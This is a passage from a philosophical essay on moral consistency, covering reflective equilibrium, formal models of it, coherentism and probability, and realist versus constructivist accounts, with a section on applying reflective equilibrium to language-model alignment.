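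Boerstler and colleagues also argue that a person who is indifferent between two patients can choose differently on different days and still be following a stable strategy. But the patients are not indifferent, so the decision-maker's consistency is not enough to answer a complaint from someone the decision affects.

### The case for a spread of answers

Some researchers think variation can be desirable. Jared Moore, then a doctoral student at Stanford, led a study that put 8,000 questions on 300 topics to several models, including paraphrases and translations. The models were fairly consistent overall but less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia. In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), Moore says that "often, we don't want perfect consistency" and that models should "represent a distribution of ideas". The reasonable worry behind this is that if many people consult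 the same model about euthanasia and always get the same answer, one side of an unresolved dispute could gain a great deal of influence.

Random variation is a poor way to represent a range of views, though, because each user normally sees only one answer. Of a hundred people who ask the 80% model about Karl, about eighty will hear that he did wrong and about twenty that he didn't, and none of them will learn that the model's answers vary. A single answer could instead give both views, with the reasons for each, and indicate which seems stronger. Everyone would then get the same information and could judge the reasons for themselves. The developer would still have to decide which views to include, since how often a view comes up in a model's runs doesn't show how reasonable it is.

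Sometimes a range of verdicts isn't enough because someone has to act, as when a hospital has one kidney and must choose which patient gets it. If the patients' claims are equal, the hospital can hold a lottery with equal odds and tell everyone that chance will decide. Letting a model's random draws decide would also be a lottery, but the patients might not know that, and the odds would depend on the temperature setting.

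## Repairing inconsistency by reflective equilibrium

The judge who condemned Dora and excused Karl can restore consistency in several ways, and logic doesn't favour one over another. Philosophers usually choose by seeking *reflective equilibrium*, the state someone reaches by adjusting verdicts, principles and background theories until they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

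### Selecting judgments and finding principles

John Rawls published an early version of the method in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). It starts from *considered judgments*, which people make in conditions that favour getting the answer right. Rawls set seven conditions:

1. The judge has nothing to fear from giving the verdict.
2. The judge has nothing to gain from it.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one.
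4. The judge has looked into the facts and heard everyone concerned.
5. The judge feels certain.
6. Competent judges give the same verdict on similar cases, at different times and places.
7. The judge did not reach the verdict by deliberately applying a moral principle.

Rawls included the last condition because he wanted to test principles against the verdicts, and a verdict derived from a principle can't test that principle. The third condition would exclude the trolley problem. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls relaxed the list. The judge should have the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly, and should set aside judgments made with hesitation. Considered judgments can still be mistaken, which is a particular worry for realists.

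The judge then looks for principles that would produce the same verdicts. In his 1951 paper, Rawls says that a good principle should also win acceptance after open discussion, settle cases that had divided people, and sometimes even override a considered judgment. For example, people often blame others for traits they could not have changed by choice, but many withdraw the blame when someone points out that it conflicts with a rule against such blame.

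### Two rounds of revision

Suppose the judge has also condemned two people for breaking promises out of laziness, a babysitter who never turned up and a builder who left a family without a roof. The principle "breaking a promise is always wrong" fits every verdict except the one on Karl. The judge must decide whether the principle or that verdict is less secure. Three other verdicts support the principle, while all the judge can say for Karl is that he told his story charmingly. The judge therefore gives up the verdict and condemns Karl. Rawls thought it desirable, though not essential, to be able to explain a discarded judgment by a factual mistake or a bias. Here the explanation would be that Karl's charm biased the judge.

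Then the judge hears about Eva, who had promised to help a friend move. On her way there, she found a man who had collapsed in the street. She stayed with him until the ambulance came and missed the move, though her friend managed without her. The principle implies that Eva acted wrongly. The judge is much surer that she didn't than that the principle is true, so this time the judge replaces the principle with "breaking a promise is wrong unless keeping it would mean neglecting something more important".

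The judge condemned Karl because of a principle the judge has since rejected, and now has to reconsider that verdict. The new principle also condemns Karl, but a different replacement, "Breaking a promise is wrong only if it leaves someone seriously worse off", excuses both him and Dora, because their friends managed. Like the new principle, it excuses Eva and condemns the babysitter and the builder. Adopting the new principle requires giving up only the judge's original verdict on Karl, while adopting the alternative requires giving up only the one on Dora.

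### Narrow and wide equilibrium

A judge who considers only verdicts and the principles that fit them can reach a *narrow* equilibrium, but may have no way to choose between two principles that both fit. Norman Daniels, in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (1979), argues that this two-level picture has helped make the problem of justifying moral theories intractable, unless one gives moral judgments a privileged status. In a *wide* equilibrium, which both Rawls and Daniels prefer, the judge also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories about, for example, human psychology and the role of morality in society.

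A theory of what promises are for might help here. People make plans around promises. If a promise were binding only when breaking it would do serious harm, they would have to predict the consequences of breaking it before they could rely on it. This favours the principle that implies both Dora and Karl acted wrongly.

Daniels adds an *independence constraint*, which requires background theories to have some support other than the verdicts that already support the principle. If the judge believes this theory of promising only because Dora seemed to act wrongly, they are counting the verdict on Dora twice. Evidence about how people make plans would be independent.

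In a wide equilibrium, the judge can also take account of findings about bias. Someone who learns that the order of cases affects verdicts can add this to their background theories and trust certain verdicts less. Peter Singer objects that a method that can absorb every criticism in this way is close to vacuous. T. M. Scanlon largely accepts this but replies that the method still doesn't let anyone exempt a class of judgments from revision or disqualify a class in advance. Scanlon's reply seems right, but it also means that the method gives a judge little help with the hard part, deciding what is less secure.

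### A formal model

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into rules that a computer can follow. They represent a topic as a list of N sentences, which a person can accept, reject or leave open, with fixed logical relations between them. A position consists of the person's *commitments* (the sentences they accept or reject) and a *theory* (a set of principles from the same list). It receives three scores, each at most 1:

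- *Account* is how well the theory fits the commitments. It equals 1 − (a/N)², where a increases by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which the person has no view.
- *Systematicity* equals 1 − ((p − 1)/m)², where p is the number of principles and m is the number of claims that follow from them, including the principles themselves. Any theory with a single principle scores 1.
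- *Faithfulness* equals 1 − (f/N)², where f is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed.

The total is a weighted average of the three. The computer starts from the initial commitments and finds the theory that gives the highest total, then finds the commitments that give the highest total with that theory. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the total never falls and that the process always ends, though it can end below the highest possible total.

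Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example with four sentences. Someone starts with three verdicts: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, and a bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. The fourth sentence is the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. It implies the verdicts on framing and pushing but contradicts the one on diverting. The formulas give these scores for three possible responses, with the weights listed in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness:

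| Response | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total at 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Total at 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | Total at 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the principle, reverse the verdict on diverting | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 | **0.9938** | 0.9725 | 0.9625 |
| Keep all three verdicts, reject the principle | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.9125 | **0.9750** | 0.9500 |
| Adopt the principle, keep all three verdicts | 0.9375 | 1 | 1 | 0.9656 | 0.9713 | **0.9875** |

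With the first set of weights, which Freivogel mainly uses, the person keeps the principle and reverses the verdict. The second set, which Freivogel uses as a check, narrowly favors keeping the verdict and dropping the principle. Dropping the principle lowers systematicity by 0.25, because the person then needs three separate principles to account for the three verdicts. Reversing the verdict lowers faithfulness by only 0.0625. Keeping the verdict therefore scores higher than reversing it only if faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity.

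With the third set of weights, the best response is to accept both the principle and the verdict that contradicts it. Beisbart and colleagues would not call this an equilibrium, because they also require the theory and the commitments to be consistent with each other. But the process can still end there, so following the method doesn't guarantee consistency.

Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method should prescribe the weights, whether they should depend on the topic, or whether each person may choose them. They concede that the last option could make the method seem arbitrary. The model also leaves out how sure the judge felt, which decided Eva's case. It treats all commitments as equally firm, although Beisbart and colleagues say that a weight for each one would be easy to add.

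### Whether different starting points converge

Freivogel ran the model from 26,000 starting points, two for each of 13,000 randomly generated topics of seven sentences each. Freivogel counted only *full* equilibria, which have the highest possible total and a theory that implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. About half of the starting points (13,621) led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of those led to exactly one. When both starting points on a topic led to exactly one, the two equilibria were the same in 27% of cases (648 of 2,444).

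Two positions can also be compatible without being identical, if someone could hold both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% in equilibrium. This overstates how much closer the positions came, because a pair counts as incompatible whenever either position is itself inconsistent. Random starting points often are inconsistent and full equilibria never are, so some of the increase comes from removing inconsistencies within each position. The average similarity of positions, compared sentence by sentence on a scale where 1 means identical, rose only from 0.46 to 0.57.

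Most of the agreement seems to come from systematicity, the preference for simple theories. When systematicity had a weight of 0.55, 34% of pairs reached the same equilibrium. The share was 15% when systematicity had a weight of 0.10 and faithfulness had 0.44, and average similarity hardly changed with those weights.

Freivogel also tested the complaint that the method can justify anything, by trying all 2,186 possible starting points on each of 30 topics. On a typical topic, about 870 starting points led to full equilibria, but there were only 22 different equilibria. The method therefore rules out most combinations of views, but it doesn't rule out any individual verdict, because on every topic each sentence belonged to some equilibrium and its negation to another.

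Real people's moral views probably overlap more than random ones do, which should help them agree. But real topics involve far more than seven sentences, and Freivogel expects this to produce more ties. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model and found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria, even though every member was sure to reach one.

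### Several equally good equilibria

One person can also have several equilibria to choose from. In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, someone starts with five commitments that are consistent but unconnected. Two rival principles each imply three of the five and contradict one of the others. The best positions built on the two principles have the same total, so the computer picks one at random. Only one of the five original commitments survives in both positions. Because the original commitments were already consistent, the person gives some up only to get a tidier theory.

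Critics object that such a method can't tell people what to believe. Rawls acknowledged that there might be no unique equilibrium, even for one person, and set the question aside. Scanlon replies that someone who finds that another careful person has reached a different equilibrium should trace where they diverged and ask at each point who made the better decision. If this reveals no mistake, Scanlon thinks the two views may be equally justified, which is pluralism rather than relativism because the claim that they are equally justified is objective.

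This is a good reply when the two people diverged because of a judgment that one of them can reconsider, but it helps less when they diverged because of a random choice. Someone who knows that an equally good equilibrium contains the opposite verdict has little reason to be confident in their own, even if it fits perfectly with everything else they believe. They could reasonably be more confident in whatever all the best equilibria share, though in the example that is only one of the original commitments.

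How much a tie between two equilibria matters also depends on what the method is for. David Brink treats equilibrium as evidence of moral facts that exist independently of it, so if two equilibria conflict, at least one contains an error. On a constructivist reading, reaching equilibrium may be part of what makes a judgment correct, so both equilibria could be correct. The steps of the method are the same on either reading.

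### A proposal for language models

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, proposes that developers use the method to decide which values to give AI language models. Brophy's main example is Constitutional AI, a training technique from the AI company Anthropic. A model criticises and revises its answers using a written list of principles, its "constitution", and is then trained on feedback from an AI model that uses the same list. Brophy thinks this resembles reflective equilibrium but objects that only the answers are revised, while the constitution stays the same.

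Brophy matches the parts of the method to parts of the training process:

| Part of the method | Brophy's candidates |
|---|---|
| Initial judgments | The mass of text from which the model first learns |
| Considered judgments | People's rankings of answers, hand-picked examples, early drafts of the constitution |
| Principles | The constitution, the goals that training rewards, the trained model's own tendencies |
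| Background theories | Ethical theories, law, psychology, the constitution |
| Equilibrium | A stable and defensible set of aims for the model |

The constitution appears in three of the five rows. Using it both as the principles and as a background theory that supports them would violate Daniels's independence constraint.

Brophy also treats the model's answers as its considered judgments when discussing tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. But a model trained to follow a constitution will tend to agree with it, so its agreement is poor evidence that the constitution is right. Rawls's seventh condition was meant to prevent this kind of circularity. Many answers would also fail his stability requirement, since models often change their verdicts when only the position of the instructions changes.

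The proposal is more convincing in Brophy's account of how developers might revise a constitution. They would draft principles, ask a wide range of people how a model should behave in particular situations, and compare both with ethical theory, law and psychology. The considered judgments would be people's verdicts, and the constitution would supply only the principles. The model would mainly provide difficult cases by behaving in ways nobody had foreseen. If it told Eva to leave the man in the street because she had made a promise, the developers might need to change the constitution, not just the answer. Brophy accepts that the designers, not the model, do the reflecting in this process.

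Brophy would automate part of this with a coherence score. Software would look for contradictions between the model's verdicts, its constitution and ethical theories, and persistent conflicts would prompt people to review the constitution. The score could be a useful alarm if someone checks the contradictions, since many of those that Nokhiz and colleagues counted were not real. Brophy also suggests using the score as a "moral loss function", a quantity that training is designed to reduce. This is riskier because the score measures how well the parts fit together but includes nothing like faithfulness, so a model could improve it by abandoning sound verdicts or making them too vague to contradict anything. Brophy has not tested any of these ideas.

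Developers have made more progress in getting models to follow principles than to question them. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to train models to reason about whatever principles they receive, including ones not seen in training. Across five models, this method won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with simply putting the principles in the model's standing instructions. Such a model could help with the step in which the judge gave up the verdict on Karl. But if it followed "breaking a promise is always wrong" perfectly, it would also condemn Eva, and someone else would have to notice that the principle was at fault.

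## Realism: inconsistency as a sign of error, coherence as evidence of truth

Reflective equilibrium gives a judge a way to make their views fit together. Realists also want those views to be true, so they need some connection between coherence and truth. Part of this connection is easy to prove, because contradictory beliefs can't both be true. At least one belief in every contradictory pair is false, even if an observer doesn't know which.

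Ten contradictory pairs of beliefs guarantee at least ten false beliefs only if no belief appears in more than one pair. If a judge thinks that nobody ever does wrong but also condemns ten people, one false belief could explain all ten conflicts. When a conflict involves more than two beliefs, a smaller share of them must be false. The verdicts on Dora and Karl conflict only given two further premises, so it follows only that at least one of the four claims is false.

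A judge's flip rate therefore limits how accurate the judge can be. A judge who hears 200 stories in two versions each and changes the verdict on 30 of them has a flip rate of 15%. If the alterations really were irrelevant, at least 30 of the 400 verdicts were wrong, so at most 92.5% were right. If there are also only two possible verdicts and one is correct, exactly one verdict in each of the 30 changed pairs was right, so at least 7.5% were right overall. Under these assumptions, a judge with flip rate f is right between f/2 and 1 − f/2 of the time. A judge who always flips is right exactly half the time, and one who never flips could be right about everything or about nothing.

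A consistent set of beliefs can be entirely false, so consistency does not establish truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* gives the example of a person who believes that they are a coffee cup, are not human, are in the kitchen cupboard and weigh seven ounces. Similarly, if a judge's moral verdicts were always right and we swapped "wrong" and "not wrong" in every one, the new verdicts would treat like cases alike just as reliably, but they would all be mistaken.

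### Coherence without foundations

Realists who value coherence often do so because they dislike the alternative, intuitionism, which holds that some moral beliefs are justified without support from any others. Sidgwick, Moore, Ross and other traditional realists were intuitionists. In *A Coherentist Moral Epistemology*, Brink observes that many later writers found this view mysterious and concluded that realism was false. Brink thinks intuitionism is no worse off than the general view that knowledge needs foundations, but defends realism with a coherentist account, on which moral beliefs are justified by their relations with other beliefs. Coherentism is a minority view among epistemologists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ethics is probably the only area where it is widely accepted.

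Sayre-McCord's *Coherentist Epistemology and Moral Theory* defends a modest version of coherentism. A belief is justified to the extent that it coheres with the person's other beliefs, but its coherence is not a reason to think it true. The reasons are the other things the person believes about the world. Sayre-McCord compares this with the theory that a rational choice is the one with the highest expected utility. Someone choosing a holiday has reasons such as the beach and the price, and the holiday's expected utility sums up those reasons without adding another. In the same way, coherence measures how much support a belief has but isn't part of that support.

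People don't have to adopt an opponent's moral view just because it is more coherent than their own. Someone who thinks that murder is wrong however much happiness it produces may admit that a utilitarian's views are more coherent than theirs. They can still reject utilitarianism, because the wrongness of murder is part of their evidence.

Support has to start somewhere, and Sayre-McCord lets it start with "permissively justified" beliefs, whose only merit is that the person has, on balance, no reason to reject them. He thinks these beliefs can support others even though they have no support themselves. He also accepts that a person's beliefs can be justified and massively false. A realist who treats coherence as evidence of truth therefore needs to know whether beliefs that individually provide little evidence of truth can provide more together.

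### What agreement is worth

Probability theory gives a fairly clear answer. Suppose that three independent signals bear on whether Karl did wrong. They might be the verdicts of three strangers who have never met. Each is right 70% of the time, whatever the truth is, and all three say that he did wrong. If the odds were even at the start, each signal multiplies them by 0.7/0.3:

(0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1, or about 93%

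One signal alone would give 70%, and two would give 84%. If the signals were no better than coin tosses, each would multiply the odds by 1 and their agreement would mean nothing. If all three strangers were repeating what the same newspaper said, the second and third would add nothing to the first, and the probability would stay at 70%. Even a suspicion of this makes a difference:

| Chance that all three signals share one source | Probability that Karl did wrong |
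|---|---|
| 0% | 93% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 100% | 70% |

In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis used the example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story to explain how coherence can justify beliefs. There are many false stories they could tell, so they are unlikely to all tell the same one by chance. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects for a robbery, and each witness names the right one only 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. When three such witnesses name the same person, the probability that they are right rises to 86%.

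This effect is weaker for moral verdicts because there are fewer ways to be wrong. If the only options are that Karl did wrong or that he didn't, two people guessing at random will agree half the time. Agreement on a detailed principle with several exceptions would be less likely to happen by chance.

Lewis thought that each witness must have some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that if the witnesses really are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if no witness was credible individually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, an entry by the philosopher Erik Olsson, sets out Olsson's proof that Lewis was right, given the usual definition of independence. Let A be the claim and E₁ and E₂ two reports of it:

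1. Independence: once it is settled whether A is true, one report doesn't affect the probability of the other.
2. No individual credibility: P(A | E₁) = P(A), and the same for E₂.
3. By Bayes's theorem, line 2 means that each report is as likely if A is false as if A is true: P(E₁ | A) = P(E₁ | not A), and the same for E₂.
4. By lines 1 and 3, the two reports together are also as likely if A is false as if A is true.
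5. So P(A | E₁ and E₂) = P(A).

Michael Huemer, who published an early argument of this kind in 1997, later decided that lines 1 and 2 don't capture what coherentists mean by independence and lack of credibility. Under his replacements, agreement can raise the probability of A but doesn't have to, so BonJour's position remains possible, though BonJour claimed more than that.

The proof is awkward for anyone who wants permissively justified beliefs to lead to truth. If a belief with nothing in its favour is no more likely to be true because someone holds it, then agreement among independent beliefs of this kind, however many there are, does not make what they agree on more probable. Sayre-McCord could reply that his theory is about justification, not probability. But then a realist would need a reason from outside the theory to expect the justified beliefs to be true.

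### More coherent but less probable

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) proved separately that no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of beliefs is more likely to be true, even when the starting beliefs are independent and individually credible.

Bovens and Hartmann, like Olsson, assume that the measure of coherence depends only on how probable the claims and their combinations are before anyone reports them. All three hold the reliability of the sources fixed, so that one set of claims can't rank above another merely because its sources are more reliable. Bovens and Hartmann also fix the prior probability that all the claims are true, while Olsson lets it vary.

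A small invented example follows the outline of Bovens and Hartmann's proof. Two judges each hold three moral beliefs. Before anyone considers how reliable the judges are, the chance that all three beliefs are true is 10% for each judge. The remaining 90% is divided differently. For judge S, there is a 20% chance that exactly one belief is false and a 70% chance that all three are. For judge T, there is a 90% chance that exactly two are false. Bayes's theorem then gives the probability that all three beliefs are true, once we learn that the judge holds them:

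| Reliability of each belief | Judge S | Judge T |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 42% | 38% |
| 90% | 81% | 90% |

T's beliefs are more probable than S's when reliability is 90%, but less probable when it is 70%. A coherence measure doesn't depend on reliability, so it ranks the two sets the same way in both rows. Whichever set it ranks as more coherent is therefore the less probable one in one of the rows. A tie would be no better, since the two sets are not equally probable in either row.

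The result refutes only the claim that more coherence *always* means more probability when everything else is equal. Staffan Angere's computer simulations suggest that, on nearly all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set is the more probable one in most cases. Some critics think that Bovens, Hartmann and Olsson should have held more things fixed, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that holding enough fixed makes the connection with truth trivial. A realist can therefore use coherence as a rule of thumb, provided that the beliefs are independent and individually credible.

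### Witnesses who have compared notes

One person's moral beliefs are unlikely to be independent evidence. The judge learned to keep promises from their parents, and that upbringing shaped the verdicts on Dora, the babysitter and the builder. If the parents were wrong about promises, all three verdicts are likely to be wrong.

Reflective equilibrium makes this worse, because the judge edits the verdicts until they agree. Suppose, generously, that the judge's first verdicts on Dora, the babysitter, the builder and Karl were independent signals, each 70% reliable, about whether it is wrong to break a promise out of laziness. Three were yes, and the one on Karl was no. The no cancels one yes, and the remaining two yeses give an 84% probability that it is wrong. But someone who sees only the final verdicts, after the judge has reversed the one on Karl, will count four yeses and arrive at 97%.

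The judge may still have been right to change the verdict on Karl, since 84% is a good reason to do so. But once the judge had decided to make the verdicts agree, they were going to agree whether or not the principle was true, so their agreement is no further evidence for it. Any evidence from coherence has to come from what the judge thought before changing any of the verdicts.

Agreement among people with different upbringings is better evidence, which fits Rawls's requirement that competent judges agree at different times and places. But it is hard to tell how independent even these people's views are. *Moral Skepticism* lists as one familiar ground for doubting moral knowledge that people's moral views seem to reflect private interest, cultural practice or biology more than they recognize independent facts. Private interests differ and cultures differ somewhat, but everyone shares much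 of the same biology.

### Isolation and unreliable starting points

The oldest complaint against coherentism, the *isolation objection*, is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it can't show that any of them match the world. A related objection is that for every coherent system there may be another that is equally coherent but incompatible with it.

Most coherentists reply by giving some beliefs a special role. BonJour gave this role to beliefs that arise spontaneously, such as the belief that there is a dog at one's feet. Paul Thagard gives the results of observation some acceptability on their own. On these views, new observations keep arriving whether or not they fit the system of beliefs, and a false system should become increasingly hard to reconcile with them.

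This reply is less convincing in ethics. Many moral beliefs arise spontaneously, as when someone sees a child being bullied and immediately thinks it wrong, but it isn't obvious that the wrongness caused the belief in the way the dog did. Sayre-McCord thinks that moral truths often help explain what people observe and believe. For example, the injustice of an institution may help explain unrest. He admits that such explanations work only if one can already rely on some moral beliefs, such as that institutions of that type are unjust. But he adds that few non-moral beliefs would pass a test that banned background beliefs either.

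He also discusses a woman whose beliefs stop responding to her experience, perhaps because of a neural accident. If the experiences still give her evidence and she ignores it, her beliefs are unjustified. If no evidence reaches her, her beliefs may remain justified, though she is in a sad situation. That seems a fair judgment of her, but it doesn't reassure a realist, who wants to know whether everyone might be in her situation in morality.

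Richard Brandt raised a similar worry about reflective equilibrium in a 1979 book. Beliefs aren't credible just because people start out with them, so fitting them together may only rearrange people's prejudices. Probability supports Brandt's worry. If three independent verdicts are each right only 40% of the time, their agreement on a claim lowers its probability from 50% to 23%.

The usual defence is to admit only considered judgments. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* adds that such a judgment must not rest on an empirical error, so a verdict on Karl would be excluded if the person making it wrongly thought he was ill. But there is no comparable way to exclude moral errors without already knowing which judgments are mistaken. Confidence is a poor guide, since prejudiced people are often confident.

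In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath sharpened the problem by imagining someone who sincerely starts from the judgment that people ought occasionally to kill at random. If the method admits this judgment, it may lead to an equilibrium that nobody could reasonably accept. If it admits only judgments that are already reasonable, much of the justification comes from whatever makes them reasonable, not from equilibrium.

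*Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues against preselecting judgments, and David Lewis also allowed any opinion as a starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reflective equilibrium notes that this is less risky than it sounds, because the process may transform the judgments it starts from. It could remove one strange judgment that conflicts with a hundred ordinary ones. But if the errors are systematic, the strange judgment might be the true one, and the process would still remove it. A realist therefore needs some reason to think that the starting judgments are better than chance.

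### The evolutionary argument

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that realists can't easily find such a reason. Evolution has greatly influenced what people value. If this influence had nothing to do with independent moral truths, people's values would match those truths only by a remarkable coincidence. If realists claim instead that evolution pushed people towards the truths, they are proposing a scientific hypothesis. Street thinks a better hypothesis is that certain values helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not those values were true.

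Making one's beliefs more coherent doesn't answer this argument, since evolution may have influenced all of them. The argument also weakens the evidence from agreement between cultures. If people everywhere feel that they owe more to their children than to strangers, natural selection could be the common source.

*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the claim that moral attitudes track moral facts, arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed. One can see how it would have helped our ancestors to detect who was likely to break a promise, but it is harder to see what they would have gained by also detecting that breaking a promise is wrong, rather than just disliking people who do it.

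David Enoch's reply does not require such an ability. He argues that evolution selects for whatever promotes survival, and that survival is good. The values evolution selected will therefore tend to match what is good, although neither caused the other. One objection is that Enoch uses a moral belief, that survival is good, to show that moral beliefs are reliable. This may be unavoidable, since people also rely on their eyes to check whether their eyes are reliable.

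A more damaging problem is that Enoch's account supports too many of our moral judgments. Natural selection probably also favoured leniency towards relatives, including the judge's leniency towards Karl if Karl is the judge's nephew. Realists who condemn that leniency must explain why evolution is a reliable guide to the value of survival but not to how we should treat relatives.

In *Five Kinds of Epistemic Arguments Against Robust Moral Realism*, Schechter dismisses most objections of this kind but considers one by far the most pressing, the difficulty of explaining why our moral beliefs are reliable. By "reliable" Schechter means only that they are true considerably more often than chance would predict. Coherence can't explain even this because, as Schechter notes, a coherent moral view picked at random would probably be far off track. Realists can still hold that our moral beliefs are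 reliable, and perhaps they are, but realists have to defend that claim on other grounds.

### Good judges who stay inconsistent

Inconsistency proves there is an error, but a good judge need not always remove the inconsistency. Suppose a careful judge has reached 100 independent verdicts, each with a 98% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The judge can reasonably believe each verdict and also believe that at least one is wrong, yet these 101 beliefs can't all be true. Philosophers call this the *preface paradox*, after authors who stand by every sentence of a book but apologise in the preface for the remaining errors.

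All the ways of restoring consistency are unattractive. The judge could stop believing that at least one verdict is wrong, although there is an 87% chance that one is. Or the judge could abandon some verdicts, but would have to abandon 66 of the 100 to have a better than even chance that all the rest are right, and about 65 of those 66 would be true.

Some philosophers respond that the judge should have degrees of confidence instead of beliefs. A judge can consistently be 98% confident in each of 100 verdicts and 13% confident that all of them are correct. But a court still has to convict or acquit, and a court that has convicted 100 people can reasonably think it has made a mistake somewhere.

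The paradox doesn't excuse every inconsistency. All 101 beliefs are needed to produce the conflict, so it guarantees only that at least one of the 101 is false. If a judge says both that Karl did wrong and that he didn't, one of just two beliefs must be false. The paradox also depends on the verdicts being independent. If they were all right or all wrong together, the chance that all 100 are right would be 98%, and the judge would have little reason to expect an error.

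Sayre-McCord's 1985 paper gives a different reason to tolerate untidiness. His target is Dworkin and Rawls's demand that people act only on a consistent, connected theory with no gaps. Dworkin based this on a responsibility to fit one's particular judgments into a coherent programme of action. Sayre-McCord replies that this demand guarantees a false theory:

1. The true moral theory is coherent in this sense.
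2. Any theory that we actually construct will differ from the true one somewhere.
3. Two different coherent theories about the same questions are incompatible, because each answers every question, so they must disagree about some act or about the reason for it.
4. So any coherent theory that we construct is incompatible with the true one.

A consistent theory with gaps can avoid this. If the judge holds that breaking a promise out of laziness is wrong, and has no view on promises made under threat, everything in the judge's theory may be true. Sayre-McCord gives a parallel from physics. Physicists once had evidence both that light is a wave and that it is made of particles. Requiring a complete theory would have forced them to adopt one view and ignore the evidence for the other. It would have been better to restrict both claims until they were compatible.

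The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on completeness. A long list of unconnected verdicts that answered every question would be just as certain to contain a mistake. Being wrong somewhere is also not a serious objection to a theory. A theory that answers 1,000 questions and gets 990 right may serve people better than one that answers 600 correctly and is silent on the rest, especially if they have to act. Sayre-McCord does show that inventing an answer merely to fill a gap is a mistake. His paper doesn't support keeping contradictions, because he still requires working theories to be consistent.

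### What a realist may infer

If a judge gives conflicting verdicts on like cases, at least one of them is wrong, and a realist has some reason to doubt the judge's other verdicts too. If a neighbour's cat influenced the verdict on Karl, it may also have influenced verdicts that nobody has checked for its effect.

What a realist may infer from the removal of a conflict depends on how the judge removed it. Before the repair, exactly one of the verdicts on Dora and Karl was right. If the judge tosses a coin and makes both verdicts match the winner, there is an equal chance that both are right and that both are wrong. The expected number of correct verdicts is still one:

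½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1

If the judge has evidence that leads to the right side 70% of the time, the expected number of true verdicts rises to 1.4. If a bias leads to the wrong side 70% of the time, it falls to 0.6. All three repairs make the judge fully consistent, so only the judge's reasons can distinguish them. Suspending judgment on both cases also removes the conflict, but the judge then gives up one true verdict along with the false one.

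Coherence is evidence that a judge's beliefs are true when those beliefs were better than chance to begin with and came from reasonably separate sources. It is stronger evidence if the beliefs agreed before anyone adjusted them. A realist could test this by asking the judge for verdicts on new cases before anyone mentions the principle, then checking whether the principle fits them. These verdicts could have gone against the principle, whereas the judge had already changed the verdict on Karl to match it.

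## Constructivism: coherence as part of what makes a judgment correct

Constructivists think a moral judgment is correct because it would survive, or follow from, a suitable standpoint or procedure. If that standpoint or procedure requires consistency, then consistency is part of what makes the judgment correct. Realists instead use coherence as evidence of moral facts that would exist without it.

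Korsgaard describes this as reversing the realist's order of explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she uses "substantive realism" for the view that there are correct procedures for answering moral questions because there are independent moral truths that those procedures track. On her own "procedural realism", there are answers to moral questions because there are correct procedures for reaching them. Both sides could agree that Karl did wrong if and only if a good procedure would condemn him, but they disagree about which of these facts explains the other.

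Rawls used gambling to show how a procedure can determine the right answer. If people make a series of fair bets, the distribution of cash afterwards is fair, whatever it is, because there is no separate standard for who should have won. By contrast, a technician can follow every instruction for a blood test and still get the wrong blood group.

The general formula for constructivism in Hussain's *A Problem for Ambitious Metanormative Constructivism* is, in effect, that for a claim P to be the case is simply for outcome O to result if subjects S were to follow procedure R in conditions C. Because the formula is hypothetical, someone can be in the wrong even if nobody ever carries out the procedure. Constructivists differ over S, R and C, and over how much of morality the formula covers. Southwood, in *Constructivism About Reasons*, calls Rawls and Scanlon "local" constructivists because they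 explain only some truths about reasons in this way. Korsgaard and Street are "global" constructivists, at least about reasons for action.

### Procedures with moral conditions built in

Under Rawls's procedure, the right principles of social justice are those that people would choose in the "original position", where nobody knows their own place in society. The procedure is designed to be impartial. Southwood plausibly reads Rawls as explaining particular truths about justice by a more general truth, that a just society is impartial in this way.

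According to Scanlon, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody seeking a free and informed agreement could reasonably reject. A principle that let people break promises out of laziness would make it hard for their friends to plan anything, so the friends could reasonably reject it. That counts against both Dora and Karl. Dora could also reasonably reject a principle that condemned only people whose friends live on the third floor.

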